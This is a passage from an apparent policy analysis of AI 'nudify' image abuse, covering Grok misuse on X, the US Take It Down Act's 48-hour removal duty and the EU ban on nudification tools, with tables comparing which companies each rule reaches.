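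The true share may have been higher. The researchers could not retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, and X may have removed some of those images because they were abusive. The researchers also had no access to private conversations.

The limits on Grok probably reduced abuse on X substantially without ending it, but nobody took a comparable sample in early January, so the size of the reduction is unknown. Nor did anyone check whether people whose requests Grok refused went to nudify sites instead, so the effect on total abuse is also unknown.

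X could still do more with little effort. Only 839 users were responsible for the 1,526 cases, and nine of them accounted for a fifth of the total, about 34 cases each. Closing repeat offenders' accounts would have removed many of the remaining images, at least until those users opened new accounts. Restricting the feature to paying users should have made new accounts more expensive, but an earlier audit cited by Fontana and colleagues objected that charging for the feature let the company earn money from it without dealing with the risk.

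### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025. Since 19 May 2026, it has required covered platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, along with any identical copies they know about (FTC, 2026). The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this rule.

IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, explains that the rule covers services that "primarily" provide a forum for material posted by users, such as social networks and many message boards. The rule doesn't obviously cover a nudify site that returns a picture to one customer and publishes nothing. The FTC nevertheless sent warning letters to 12 nudify sites urging them to comply immediately, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). A court may eventually have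 to decide how far the rule applies to such sites.

The rule should help people whose requests platforms used to ignore. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers reported test images to X. X removed none of the images reported as nonconsensual nudity within three weeks, but quickly removed those reported for copyright infringement. Copyright law already put pressure on platforms to act, so a similar duty for intimate images could get them taken down much sooner.

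The removal duty will do less to reduce the supply of images. A victim has to discover an image before asking for its removal, and the person who made it can produce another for about 31 cents. An altered copy may also need a new request. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign of removals on the three forums they studied, but their data ended in September 2025, eight months before the duty began. No study has yet measured removals or new images since it began.

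### The European ban on nudify apps

The European Union banned nudification tools themselves through Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), and the ban began to apply on 2 December.

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes a ban on putting AI systems on the EU market for the purpose of making sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers offering systems, possibly including general image editors, that lack reasonable measures to prevent this. It applies to "deployers" too, the organisations and professionals who use such systems. Suitable safeguards include detecting abuse and designing the system to handle harmful requests safely,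 according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The American and European rules reach different companies.

| | US removal rule | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| Nudify service | Only if it is mainly a forum for users' posts | Yes |
| General image tool without safeguards | Only if it is mainly a forum for users' posts | Yes |
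| Social network or message board | Yes, within 48 hours of a request | Only for AI tools it offers itself |
| App store, host, registrar or payment company | Only for a forum it runs | No specific duty |

The last row leaves out most of the suppliers that a nudify site depends on. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper from Agora, recommends that the EU require app stores, payment companies, hosts and registrars to check whom they serve. It also recommends that search engines drop every result for a domain once the authorities have seized it. The paper notes that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing an image.

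A search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography, but found live manipulated images of only eight. Many of the other 42 appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudify tool beside a politician's portrait or biography. Removing individual images would not affect those pages, because the illegal image doesn't exist until a visitor makes it.

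Suppliers with stronger duties might cut off too much, as cautious payment companies did with legal adult games when they went further than anyone had asked. A nudify service that openly advertises undressing people in photographs is easier to identify than an offensive game. General image editors would be harder to deal with, because their suppliers can't easily judge whether the editors' safeguards are reasonable.

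The European Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudify tools from spreading through their services. The ban had little visible effect on its first day. On the afternoon of 2 December, nine of the ten leading sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU. The tenth, whose terms were governed by Estonian law, seemed to have been taken down. Regulators had barely had time to open a case, and operators with companies in Belize or the Seychelles may not pay if they are fined.

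Agora's October count can serve as a baseline for judging the ban. The leading sites had over six million visits from the EU that month, about 16% of their total. If the ban works, visits from the EU should fall while those from elsewhere hold steady. Researchers would also have to track new sites and check whether more visitors are using VPNs to appear to be outside the EU.
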